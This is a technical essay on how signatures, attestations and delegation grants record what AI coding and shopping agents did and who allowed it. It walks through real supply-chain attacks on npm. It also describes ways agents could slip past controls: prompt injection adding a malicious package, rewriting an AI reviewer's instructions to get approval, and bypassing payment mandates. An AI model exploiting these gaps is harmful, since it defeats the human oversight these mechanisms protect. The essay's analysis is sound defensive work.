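Many badges don't involve a personal key. When someone edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key. In *Claimed or Attested?*, Mockus (2026) examined 5.87 billion public commits and found that 17.6% were signed. Of the 62.6 million authors, about half had no signed commits, and about half had signatures only from a platform such as GitHub. Only 0.74% had a commit signed with a personal key. More than 30 million authors had commits signed with GitHub's website key.

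Even a personal key may be used by more than one person. Mockus found about 32,000 cases in which one key had signed under two names that the matching software treated as different people. In 72% of these cases, nothing suggested that the names belonged to one person, and Mockus concludes that two people were sharing the key.

Even before AI agents arrived, a badge on a typical author's commit meant that someone had logged in to GitHub as that author. The badge helps rule out a stranger who merely typed the author's name, but it doesn't distinguish the author from an agent that the author has logged in.

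Commits with different hashes can also carry the same signed content and the same badge. Programmers refer to commits by their hashes, and security teams sometimes block a malicious commit by listing its hash. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (2026) describes three ways to alter a signed commit so that its hash changes but its signature still verifies, and GitHub marked the altered copies "Verified" too. These methods don't let anyone forge a change, because the signed content stays the same, but a block on the original hash would miss the copy.

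### Copilot's own signature

In 2019, GitHub began signing bots' commits by default (Hutchings, 2019). Commits by its AI coding agent, Copilot, were initially unsigned, so the agent could not be used in projects that accepted only signed commits. *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* (2025) recommended relaxing that requirement so that developers could use the agent.

GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), from March, describes commits that name Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as the co-author. Each commit message contains a permanent link to a log of the agent's session. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), from 3 April, the agent now signs every commit, and the resulting badge is meant to give confidence "that the commit was genuinely made by the agent".

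GitHub's announcement doesn't specify whose key the agent uses. GitHub almost certainly controls the key, since the agent runs on GitHub's servers and GitHub states that it has no access to users' private signing keys. Its general rule for bots also supports this, because a bot's commit gets the badge only if the bot has authenticated as itself and supplied no custom author, committer or signature.

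GitHub's signature is much better evidence than one from a key that a developer shares with an agent. Rather like a European seal, it identifies the service that produced the commit and shows that nobody has altered it since. The co-author line is also more reliable here than usual, because GitHub knows which account gave the task and its signature covers the line. But the person named as co-author has not signed anything. They only asked for the work, and may not have seen any of the result.

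GitHub never designed its signed-commit requirement to guarantee that a person with a key vouched for each change, and bots have been able to satisfy it since 2019. Some teams may still have treated it as a rough guarantee. After the April change, teams that want a person to vouch for every commit clearly need a different rule.

### Who may sign off?

The Linux kernel's current guidance, *AI Coding Assistants*, states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags". An agent may find a bug, write a fix and commit it, but it must never send anything itself. The human who submits the fix has to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. The policy grew out of a meeting of maintainers in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed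 that human accountability for patches was non-negotiable and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome.

The guidance's reason is that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. This is partly right, because the certificate lets contributors rely on what "some other person" certified, and an agent isn't a person. But American law often treats what software does as the act of its user, so a court might well hold a developer to a sign-off that they set an agent to add.

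I find the practical argument stronger.

 

A project can question a human contributor, refuse their later patches and expect them to care about their reputation. It can't do any of this with a model that has no memory of the patch, so if the agent could sign off alone, the sign-off line wouldn't name anyone the project could hold accountable.

QEMU, an open-source computer emulator, started from the same certificate but adopted a stricter rule in 2025, declining contributions believed to contain AI-generated code. The project reasoned that contributors must understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit, and that this status is legally unsettled for a model's output. On that view, a human sign-off doesn't help, because the human has no basis for certifying the code either.

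Under the kernel's rule, the human who signs off on a patch accepts the risk of infringement without a good way to check for it. Reviewing the patch shows what the code does, but not whether the model reproduced it from somebody else's program. Assigning the risk to the human is reasonable, but the sign-off is weaker evidence of where the code came from than it was when contributors wrote their own patches.

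In *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, Posch (2026) writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, and describes the Linux kernel as an experiment in the opposite approach. Linus Torvalds, the kernel's founder, rejects any rule against particular tools. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports his view that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

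People will surely sign off on code they haven't read, which is an obvious objection to the kernel's rule. Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey admitted to approving some of their agents' actions without close review. But the kernel's rule still makes an unread sign-off a breach of the duty to review. Under the certificate alone, the same sign-off can be true, because someone can have the right to submit code they have never looked at.

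So the rule ensures that a particular human is at fault if no human has read the patch, though it can't guarantee that one has. This seems enough to justify reserving the line for people, but not to treat it as proof of review. A project that needs such proof should look for other evidence, such as the contributor's answers to questions about the code.

### Labels for the AI's part

The kernel project also tried to record when contributors had used AI. From Linux 7.0, released in April 2026, patches written with AI help were supposed to include an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model version. In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening this to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. At least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before accepting patches.

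Kernel developers disagreed about whether even the shorter label was worth keeping. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wrote that it was already useful for many patches in his areas. Vlastimil Babka, replying to a question about enforcement, said it was impossible because people can deny having used AI. David Hildenbrand found the label of limited help in daily work because he couldn't tell whether AI had been used in a patch without it, or how AI had been used in a patch with it. The same label could cover a patch that a model wrote from one prompt and a patch that a person had carefully reviewed.

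By October the figures supported the sceptics. Linuxiac reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the nearly finished Linux 7.3 had a label disclosing AI use, although developers believed AI use was much wider. If half the commits had involved AI, including every labelled one, then 40 of every 90 unlabelled commits, or 44%, would have involved it too. Learning that a commit had no label would then lower a reader's estimate of the chance that it involved AI only from 50% to 44%.

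Kroah-Hartman came to support dropping the requirement, and the kernel's current guidance no longer includes it. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. LPAR objects that nobody will easily know whether AI-generated code caused a later defect. This is a real loss because the cover letter isn't stored with the code, though anyone investigating a patch could still look for it in the mailing list's archive.

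Other projects rely on "Co-authored-by" lines, such as the "Co-Authored-By: Claude" that Anthropic's tools use. These lines are weak evidence of who wrote the code. Morrison notes that any committer can paste in any text, so a person can credit a model that wrote nothing or delete the credit from a commit that a model wrote entirely. According to the vendor blog Penligent, Microsoft's code editor VS Code changed a default setting so that it would credit Copilot for all AI-generated code, including short completions that appear as the programmer types. A commit with one accepted suggestion could then have the same line as a commit written by an agent.

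Claude's convention normally lists the human as a commit's author and the model as co-author, while Copilot's cloud agent lists itself as author and the human as co-author. Someone counting "Co-authored-by" lines would need to know which tool made each commit to learn anything about who did the work.

### A proposal to rank contributors

Morrison's proposal would replace these loose labels with a stricter set. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Morrison submitted it as an individual, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The August 2026 version expires in February 2027.

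The draft sorts contributors into three tiers according to whether they can hold keys:

- A "Sovereign" is a human or an organisation with its own key. It appears on an "Acted-By" line.
- A "Bot" is an autonomous agent with a limited key, working under authority that a Sovereign has delegated. It appears on an "Executed-By" line.
- An "Instrument" is an AI model or other tool. It has no key, cannot sign, and appears on a "Drafted-With" line.

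Software that checks these lines must reject a commit that lists a contributor on the wrong line, such as a model on the "Acted-By" line. The lines would distinguish the agent from the model inside it, which "Co-Authored-By: Claude" does not do, but they wouldn't always identify a person, because a company can be the Sovereign.

The Sovereign signs the *tree hash*, a digest of a snapshot of the project's files. An ordinary Git signature also covers the previous commit, the author and committer names, and the message. Morrison chose the narrower target so that signatures would survive when developers tidy the project's history, for example by rewording a message. The draft overstates this benefit by counting rebasing, which moves a change onto another version of the project, among the operations that leave the tree hash unchanged. The snapshot includes every file, so if the other version differs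 anywhere else, the hash changes and the signature fails.

The narrower target also has a serious drawback, because the signature doesn't cover the new labels. Someone could copy a signed commit, delete its "Drafted-With" line or name a different model, and the signature would still verify. If another person can change a label after signing, a false label can't be attributed to the signer, as Morrison argues it can.

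Leaving the previous commit out of the signed data also causes a problem. Suppose a stranger adds a malicious package, and the developer then corrects a spelling mistake and signs the resulting snapshot. Somebody could merge the two commits into one and keep the developer's signature, which would appear to endorse adding the package. Morrison accepts that the scheme cannot distinguish commits that have the same files but different histories. He proposes an optional entry in a public log to fix this, but has not yet specified the log.

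The draft is more convincing about what a signature doesn't prove. Under its rules, a valid signature shows only that the key's holder asserted that snapshot at the time of signing. The draft forbids software from presenting the signature as evidence that the signer wrote or reviewed the code, that the listed tools did or didn't take part, or that an agent stayed within its authority. It also forbids concluding from a missing "Executed-By" line that no agent was involved. The same limits apply to the commit signatures that developers use today.

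### The agent's commit to the library

In the running example, the agent signed its commit with the developer's key. Git would normally have listed the developer as author and committer, because it takes both names from the settings on the developer's computer. If the developer had added the public key to a GitHub account, GitHub would label the commit "Verified", just like one written by hand.

If the agent had also added a "Signed-off-by" line with the developer's name, that line would be a claim about copyright that no person had considered. The claim could still be true, even in the version where the commit adds a package that steals passwords from the library's users, because the package could have a suitable open-source licence and the developer could have the right to submit it.

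If the developer had given the task to Copilot's cloud agent instead, the commit would name Copilot as author and the developer as co-author, carry GitHub's signature, and link to the session log. A client could see at once that an agent had made the change and who had asked for it, but would still have no evidence that the developer had read it.

A library that followed the kernel's rule could get that evidence more easily. The agent would commit the fix under its own name and key, without a sign-off. The developer would review the fix and add the sign-off. Because this changes the commit message, it invalidates the agent's signature, and the developer would have to sign the amended commit. If the agent cannot use the developer's key, that second signature shows that the developer took a separate step after the agent had finished. The library would need to keep the original commit, with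 the agent's signature, elsewhere as a record of what the agent produced.

If the developer merges the fix with GitHub's "Rebase and Merge" button, GitHub adds a modified copy of the commit to the main history without a verified signature. GitHub suggests rebasing and merging on the developer's own computer instead, where the developer can sign the result, although an agent with access to the same key could sign it too.

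## What do build attestations say when an agent takes part?

A build attestation usually contains the same information whether or not an agent takes part. It is a signed statement from a build service about how it turned source code into a package, and no person signs it in either case. It can be good evidence of where a package came from, but not that the code is safe. At least twice in 2026, attackers published malware with valid, accurate attestations.

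### Signatures that machines make for other machines

Most people install software as a finished package. They can read the source code of an open-source library, but they can't easily tell whether the package they downloaded came from that code. Build attestations are meant to link a package to its source code.

Many build attestations use a format called in-toto. Its *Statement layer specification* defines the core of an attestation as a statement with three main parts. The subject is the package, identified by its digest. The predicate type is the kind of claim being made, such as build provenance or the result of a security scan. The predicate contains the claim. A signed envelope wraps the statement. Because in-toto matches subjects purely by digest, an attestation still applies to a package after someone renames it, but not after a single byte changes.

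According to in-toto, attestations are intended for automated policy engines, programs that accept or reject packages by fixed rules. So one machine signs the statement and another checks it, often without a person reviewing either step. This was normal practice before AI agents began writing code.

SLSA (pronounced "salsa", short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework, maintained by a project of the same name, for judging how far to trust such statements. It grades builds on three levels:

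1. The package has a provenance statement.
2. A hosted build platform ran the build and authenticated the statement.
3. The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another, and keeps its signing keys out of their reach.

SLSA is designed around trusting a small number of platforms and using software to check everything they produce. The SLSA project acknowledges that a package's level doesn't show whether its developers followed secure coding practices, and that it offers little protection against an organisation that publishes malware on purpose. The level also doesn't cover the package's dependencies.

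### Keys that last for minutes

A build service that signs every release with the same key has to guard that key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by giving each build a new key. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes how this works on GitHub's build service:

1. The build job obtains an identity token from GitHub, a temporary credential that names the repository and the workflow. (A workflow is a file of instructions for the build service.)
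2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that workflow. The certificate expires within minutes.
3. The job signs the statement with the key.
4. Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, records the signature and the certificate.
5. The job discards the private key.

The certificate names a workflow, so nobody should mistake the signature for a person's. But who controlled the key now depends on who controlled the workflow while it ran. Red Hat writes that this method leaves "nothing to leak", which is too optimistic, because the identity token is worth stealing while it is valid.

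### The release in the running example

A simplified provenance statement for the release that the agent triggered might look like this:

```
{
  "subject": { "name": "library-2.4.1.tgz", "digest": "5f2c...e91a" },
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildType": "run a workflow from a repository",
    "externalParameters": {
      "repository": "library", "ref": "v2.4.1", "workflow": "release.yml"
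    },
    "resolvedDependencies": { "gitCommit": "9ab4...07d3" },
    "builder": "hosted build service",
    "startedOn": "14:02", "finishedOn": "14:06"
  }
}
```

The build service signs the whole statement, but it doesn't vouch for every field in the same way:

| Field | What it asserts | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The build produced a file with this digest | The build service |
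| predicateType, buildType | How to read the other fields | The build service |
| externalParameters | Somebody requested this version, built by this workflow | The agent chose the values, and the build service confirms what it received |
| resolvedDependencies | The build used this commit | The build service, which need not list everything the build used |
| builder | This platform ran the build | The build service, about itself |
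| startedOn, finishedOn | When the build ran | The build service |

The SLSA specification treats external parameters as untrusted, so whoever checks the statement has to compare them with what the project normally uses. The checker must also decide which signers to trust for which builders. For example, the checker might accept a statement about Google's build service if Google signed it, but not if GitHub did.

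Every field describes the build process. If the commit had added the package that steals users' passwords, the digests would be different, but a reader would learn nothing from the difference. The standard format also has no field for who wrote the code, who read it or who started the build.

Build platforms may add fields to an attestation, and SLSA's example is a field that records whether somebody reviewed the code. SLSA recommends that a checker that ignores an added field should never accept a package it would otherwise have rejected. For labelling agents' work, a field such as "reviewed by a person" therefore works better than one such as "written by an agent". A checker can reject every package that lacks the review field, but if it rejects packages labelled as written by an agent, it will accept an agent's package when the label is missing.

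### Accurate attestations on malicious packages

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites, distributed through the npm package registry. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They didn't steal a publishing password or forge a signature. The attack had four steps:

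1. A day earlier, an attacker copied the project's repository and proposed a harmless-looking change to the original. One of TanStack's workflows automatically ran the attacker's code with the project's own privileges.
2. That code planted malware in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse.
3. When the maintainers merged unrelated changes, the release workflow loaded the poisoned cache. The malware then read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory.
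4. The malware used the token to publish packages and to have Sigstore certify their attestations.

The attestations named GitHub's hosted machines as the builder, TanStack's repository as the source, and the release workflow on the main branch as the process. SLSA (2026) confirms that all of this was accurate and that nobody could have distinguished these attestations from those on legitimate packages. The malware did run inside that workflow on those machines, although the project's maintainers hadn't put it there.

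Outsiders noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. They might have taken far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken TanStack's tests. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure", but the usual tools for verifying provenance don't check that status. The malware stole credentials from the computers that installed it and used them to infect other projects, eventually reaching more than 170 packages.

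Several reports described the packages as having level 3 provenance. The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, and that a level 3 platform would have stopped one build from poisoning another's cache. The project has a reputation to defend, but it seems right, since level 3 explicitly forbids what the attackers did. It also concedes that once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow, no check on the attestation can undo the damage.

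A second attack, a few weeks later, would have been harder to stop at the build stage. Malware in a code editor extension gave attackers control of a GitHub account with access to Red Hat's repositories. On 29 May they used it to add malicious code and compromised 32 npm packages, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). Red Hat found no compromised versions in its products. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the affected packages together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week and that the malicious versions had valid SLSA provenance.

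In this case the malware was already in the source code. The attackers had pushed commits that bypassed code review, and the build service packaged them as instructed. Even a perfectly isolated build service would have done the same. A customer could have caught the problem only by asking for evidence about how the commits got into the repository.

### Writing, configuring and starting the build

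Neither attack depended on an AI agent, but an agent could leave its user with much the same evidence. If a prompt injection led the developer's agent to add the malicious package to the library, the release's provenance would still be valid and correct in every field.

When an agent only writes source code, the attestation doesn't change. The build service records which commit it used, as it would for any author.

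An agent that edits the build instructions poses a bigger problem. SLSA encourages projects to keep these instructions in the repository so that checking the commit covers them too. But an agent that can commit code may also be able to change how the package is built, while the provenance still lists "release.yml" as the workflow. A customer who checks only the workflow's name would miss the change. GitHub advises reviewers of its Copilot agent's work to be especially alert to edits to workflow files. By default, workflows don't run on the agent's changes until a person clicks a button, though a team can turn this safeguard off.

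The build platform's level also affects how far a customer has to trust an agent. At level 2, according to the SLSA project, a customer is trusting every developer who can influence the build, because any of them could compromise it. The customer is then also trusting any agent with the same access, even without knowing about it. At level 3, the agent can't get at the platform's signing key or interfere with other builds, but it can still write bad instructions for its own build.

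An agent's involvement matters least when the agent only starts the build. Level 3 requires the platform to record every outside parameter that can influence the result, so a customer can check the agent's request even without knowing that an agent made it.

### Can an AI be the second reviewer?

Build provenance does not cover how a commit got into the repository. SLSA added a source track for this in version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 adds a permanent history, with evidence of who changed what, and level 3 requires the hosting platform to enforce the project's own rules. Level 4 requires two people to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the one that releases come from.

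Two-party review was controversial within the project. SLSA (2025) calls it the strongest control against many attacks on source code, but acknowledges that it can be very difficult for small projects. The designers required it only at level 4, the top level, so that a project with a single maintainer could still reach level 3. That maintainer might now hope to reach level 4 by using an AI as the second reviewer.

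SLSA's *Source* requires two "trusted persons" and defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. One trusted person can upload a change and another can review it, or two can review a change that somebody else uploaded. Because a trusted person must be human, an AI's review doesn't count towards the two, though it can be a useful extra.

The rule unintentionally gives teams a reason to let agents share developers' accounts, which NIST advises against. If an agent uploads a change under its own account, two people have to review it because the uploader isn't a person. If it uploads the same change through the developer's account, the platform treats the upload as a trusted person's and requires only one other person to review it.

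GitHub removes some of this incentive for its own agent. When a developer asks Copilot for a change, that developer's approval doesn't count towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve it. This also stops one person from acting as both parties through a bot, which an earlier version of SLSA's threat list warned about. SLSA's rule would require a second reader, but a project that requires one approval could still merge a change that only one person has read, because the developer who asked for it may never have looked at the code.

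Since 1 September 2026, GitHub has also allowed administrators to let Copilot's code reviewer submit approvals that count towards a project's requirement, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. If it is on, an agent can submit a change through the developer's account, Copilot can approve it, and a project that requires one approval can merge it without any person having read it. Such a merge meets GitHub's approval rule but not SLSA's level 4.

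SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review. Its examples are bots that copy code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies. An organisation might try to stretch this exemption to an AI agent that merges its own work, and a customer who saw only "level 4" wouldn't know. However, SLSA also requires that nobody can "unilaterally" influence a trusted robot's identity or codebase. An AI agent may fail this test, because anyone who can get text in front of it may be able to influence what it does. A prompt directs a language model in much the way that code directs an ordinary bot, even if the prompt isn't part of the codebase.

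According to GitHub, Copilot's reviewer reads a project's custom review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes, so whoever proposes a change can also rewrite the instructions for reviewing it. GitHub does this so that people can try out new instructions before merging them, which is sensible when the reviewer only leaves comments but much harder to defend when its approval counts. Administrators can limit which files Copilot may approve, and they would be wise to exclude the instruction files.

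SLSA seems right to reserve level 4 for people, at least for now. Level 4 is meant partly to stop one person from subverting a project alone, and an AI reviewer that takes instructions from the author does little to prevent that, though it may well find bugs that a tired colleague would miss. An AI reviewer whose instructions the author couldn't change would offer some independence. A project could report AI reviews under a separate name, since SLSA lets organisations add their own labelled claims to the summary of a commit's source level. Customers could then decide how much weight to give an AI's approval.

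They would also need evidence of the human reviews. TODO Group (2026), a network of companies' open-source offices, describes a demonstration that combines in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore for AI-assisted contributions. The demonstration requires a set number of human approvals before a merge and records them as evidence that stays with the software. The agent's operating instructions are in a versioned file, so people can review those too. The record can't show how carefully anyone read the code, but it would have been useful to customers in the Red Hat case, where the attackers skipped review altogether.

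### Signed models and signed agent descriptions

Developers have begun using the same tools for the parts of an AI agent. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, uses Sigstore to sign model files, which contain the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A model that learned something harmful from its training data would still pass the signature check.

A signature on a model file also helps only people who have the file. Most users of a hosted model never see the file and have to trust the provider about which model answered them. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposed a longer chain of signatures that would cover the training data, the model file, its deployment and each output. Each record would include a digest of the one before it. The proposal was one person's Internet-Draft, which expired in October 2026.

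In the draft's sample record for training data, a process claim can easily be mistaken for a quality claim. The record covers 15 million documents and states that all of them are licensed and that a screening test flagged none as poisoned. The provider's signature would make it hard to deny having made these claims, but the claims could still be false. By Sharif's own account, about 250 poisoned documents can compromise a model of any size. In a set of 15 million, that is one document in 60,000, and the signature would cover any poisoned documents along with the rest.

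Signing each output wouldn't fully solve the hosted-model problem either. A provider that secretly switched to a cheaper model could sign that model's answers under the expensive model's digest. The hardware evidence in the draft's deployment record might prevent this if it covered the model actually running.

Signatures can also cover an agent card, a document describing an agent's identity and skills that it may present when it contacts another agent. In its post on Sigstore, Red Hat warns that an attacker could replace a card after a developer writes it and before another agent reads it. Red Hat's Rossoctl, a program for managing agents, can therefore check two signatures. One shows which workflow and repository produced the card, and the other shows that the card belongs to the program now presenting it. Red Hat states that neither signature proves the agent has the skills it lists.

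Rossoctl can block a card whose Sigstore signature fails, but it accepts cards without one so that older agents keep working. An attacker who could replace a signed card might therefore get past the check by substituting an unsigned one. An organisation should start rejecting cards without signatures once all its agents have signed cards.

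## How can a signature show what the agent was allowed to do?

The user can show what an agent is allowed to do by signing a grant that names the agent's public key, the acts the agent may perform, the limits and an expiry time. The agent then signs each act with its own key. The agent's signature alone can't show that the act was allowed, so anyone who relies on the act checks both signatures and compares the act with the grant.

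With this arrangement, the agent's signature no longer has to be presented as the user's. But the grant covers a class of acts, so it is not evidence that the user wanted any particular act.

### Delegation and impersonation

For the $4,000 order, the developer might sign a grant like this:

```
{
  "granted_by": "developer's public key",
  "agent": "agent's public key",
  "may": "buy test capacity",
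  "maximum": "5,000 USD per order",
  "expires": "18:00 today"
}
```

The seller's software would then make four checks:

1. The developer's signature on the grant is valid, and the key really is the developer's.
2. The agent's signature on the order is valid under the key in the grant.
3. The order is for test capacity, costs no more than $5,000 and arrived before 18:00.
4. The developer has not withdrawn the grant, and the agent has not already used it up.

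The fourth check needs fresh information from somebody, because the developer's signature on the grant stays valid even if the developer changes their mind.

In the running example, the agent signed with the developer's own key. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a January 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this kind of arrangement impersonation. As far as the recipient can tell, the request comes from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity, and the recipient can see that it is acting for someone else.

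Impersonation can have limits too. The developer could lend the agent a credential that works for one hour at one shop. This would reduce the possible damage, but the shop's records would still show only the developer.

### Token exchange

OAuth is a widely used system for letting one program use an online service on a person's behalf without knowing the person's password. The program presents a token, a short-lived credential from an authorization server. Token exchange extends this to programs that act for others:

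1. The agent sends the server a token that represents the user. It can add one that represents the agent.
2. The server checks the tokens and applies its own policy.
3. The server issues a new token, which may work for only one service and for only a short time. In the standard's example it lasts one minute.
4. If the server chooses delegation, the new token can include an "act" claim, a field that identifies the agent alongside the user.

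This is weaker than a signed grant in that the server writes the "act" claim, and the service that receives the token sees no signature from the user or the agent. The service has to trust the server about who delegated what. That trust is reasonable inside one company, which runs the server anyway, but less so for a seller dealing with a stranger's agent. The server also decides whether to identify the agent, so a system can use token exchange and still let the agent impersonate the user.

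Revoking the user's original token does not revoke the agent's new one unless the system's operators have arranged for that. Short token lifetimes reduce this problem.

The authenticated delegation framework that Tobin South and others proposed in 2025 comes closer to a signed grant. OAuth's existing login tokens identify the user. The framework adds a token that identifies the agent and a delegation token that links the agent to the user and sets the agent's limits. The user signs the delegation token, so a service has evidence of the grant that the server could not have produced by itself. The framework does not appear to have become a standard. According to *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026), a later white paper that South led for the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards, concluded that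 adapting existing protocols would not be enough.

### Chains of agents

The developer's agent might pass the purchase to a buying agent, which asks a third agent to place the order. Under the usual safety rule, no agent may pass on more authority than it received. If the developer allows $5,000, the first agent can allow the buying agent $4,500, and the buying agent can allow the third agent $4,000. A grant of $6,000 anywhere in the chain would be invalid.

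Token exchange can list every agent in such a chain by nesting one "act" claim inside another. But *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the claim leaves out the limits at each step. The seller sees only the final permissions and can't tell whether an agent in the middle widened them. A delegating agent also leaves no cryptographic evidence that it agreed to the step.

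Liu and colleagues propose a list of delegation records, one for each step. Each record's permissions must be equal to or narrower than those in the record before it. The authorization server signs every record. The delegating agent can sign it too, but if it doesn't, the seller is again relying on the server alone. The server can also pause the process and ask the user, for example when an agent tries to delegate to one it has never used before.

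Several groups are trying to close the same gap. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six formats that differ in how much of the chain they disclose and verify. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposed a consistent way to describe delegated agents, and followed it in July with a draft on linked proofs from the agents themselves. All of these are individual proposals to the IETF, not standards. Liu and colleagues' draft expires on 8 December 2026 unless they renew it.

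Narrowing each grant also doesn't limit the total. Suppose the first agent has $5,000 to spend and gives two buying agents $4,500 each. Both grants are narrower than the original, but together they allow $9,000 of spending. Liu and colleagues cover only linear chains and leave more complicated patterns to later work. Surapani and colleagues list "aggregation bounds", or limits on what individually permitted actions can add up to, among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. Enforcing such a limit requires someone to keep a running total, which a signature on a single order doesn't provide.

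### A payment protocol with signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies the two-signature design to shopping. Google announced it in September 2025 and later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (28 April 2026). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group developing specifications for agent payments.

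Version 0.2, published alongside the donation, added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. Lumar (2026), a vendor that tracks such protocols, had found no verified third-party production deployment of AP2 by 28 July, so it is unclear whether anyone outside the project relies on it for real sales yet.

AP2 calls its signed grants mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom. Each can be "closed", meaning that it applies to one exact order, or "open", meaning that it sets conditions for an order that doesn't exist yet. (Descriptions of the 2025 version use the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".)

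Suppose the seller of the machine capacity used AP2 and the developer was at the computer. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent assembles an order for, say, 1,000 machine-hours at $4 each. The seller signs the resulting checkout, which fixes the items and the $4,000 price.
2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that order.
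3. A "trusted surface" displays both to the developer. This is a program that must not use a language model, such as a wallet app.
4. The developer approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with the developer's key.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the service that holds the developer's card details. The provider checks it and releases a payment token.
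6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the seller, who checks the mandate against the order and starts the payment.
7. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

Here the developer signs the actual order, and the agent only carries documents around. If the developer is away, the developer signs open mandates beforehand, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. The full set of documents is then:

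| Document | Who signs it | What it covers | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Seller | 1,000 machine-hours for $4,000 | Seller, before accepting the order |
| Open checkout mandate | Developer | Acceptable items and sellers, the agent's key, an expiry time | Seller |
| Open payment mandate | Developer | A $5,000 limit, acceptable payees, the agent's key, an expiry time | Credential provider, card network and payment processor |
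| Closed checkout mandate | Agent | This checkout, identified by its digest | Seller |
| Closed payment mandate | Agent | $4,000 to this seller from this card | Credential provider, card network and payment processor |
| Receipts | Seller and payment processor | Whether they accepted the closed mandates | Whoever investigates a dispute |

The expiry time is optional, but AP2 recommends making it as short as the task allows. In the documentation's example, the open mandates last an hour.

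Where the table lists "Developer", AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key after getting the user's consent. The seller would then rely on the company's statement that the developer agreed, and would need to decide separately whether to trust each such company. AP2 requires the company to keep that key inaccessible to the agent.

Test capacity is also harder to specify than a pair of shoes. AP2's standard condition for items lists exact product codes and quantities, so it works only if the developer already knows which machines the tests need and for how long. The developer could apparently omit this condition and limit only the seller and the price. The parties could also define a new condition, such as "computing capacity only", but a seller whose software didn't recognise it would have to treat it as unmet. The seller can then ask for the developer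 to approve the order directly.

### What the seller could prove

Suppose the developer was away and later says, "I never agreed to this." The seller can produce the checkout, both checkout mandates and the receipt. If nobody stole a key, these records show that the developer authorized this agent to buy these items from this seller, and that the agent ordered them before the grant expired. This is much better evidence than the seller had in the original example, where it saw only a click from a customer account.

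The seller can't prove from these documents that $4,000 was within the limit. The limit is in the open payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor. One of them would have to produce it, and an investigator could then use the checkout's digest to confirm that both sets of mandates are for the same order. AP2 separates the documents to protect users' privacy, but leaves others to set the rules for keeping and retrieving them. A seller should probably agree with its payment processor in advance on how long each will keep its documents.

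According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, documents that pass all the dispute checks can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". That is true when the user approves the order in person. In an unattended purchase, the developer saw the conditions but not the order or any terms that came with it.

The mandates can also stop a purchase, which may matter more in practice than winning a dispute. If the developer had set a limit of $500, the credential provider would have had to refuse the $4,000 payment. But this works only if the agent has no other way to pay. An agent that can use a card saved in the seller's ordinary checkout can bypass the mandate.

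Repeat purchases are a weak point. The $5,000 limit applies to each payment, so two $4,000 orders would both fall within it. Under AP2, the agent must not reuse an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected, and ordinary code around the language model is supposed to enforce this. Credential providers and card networks "may" reject overlapping orders but don't have to. This is surprising because the rest of AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and that every agent is a potential attacker. It would be safer to require the credential provider to add up what the agent has spent, as the verifier already does under AP2's budget condition for recurring purchases.

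### A grant covers a class of acts

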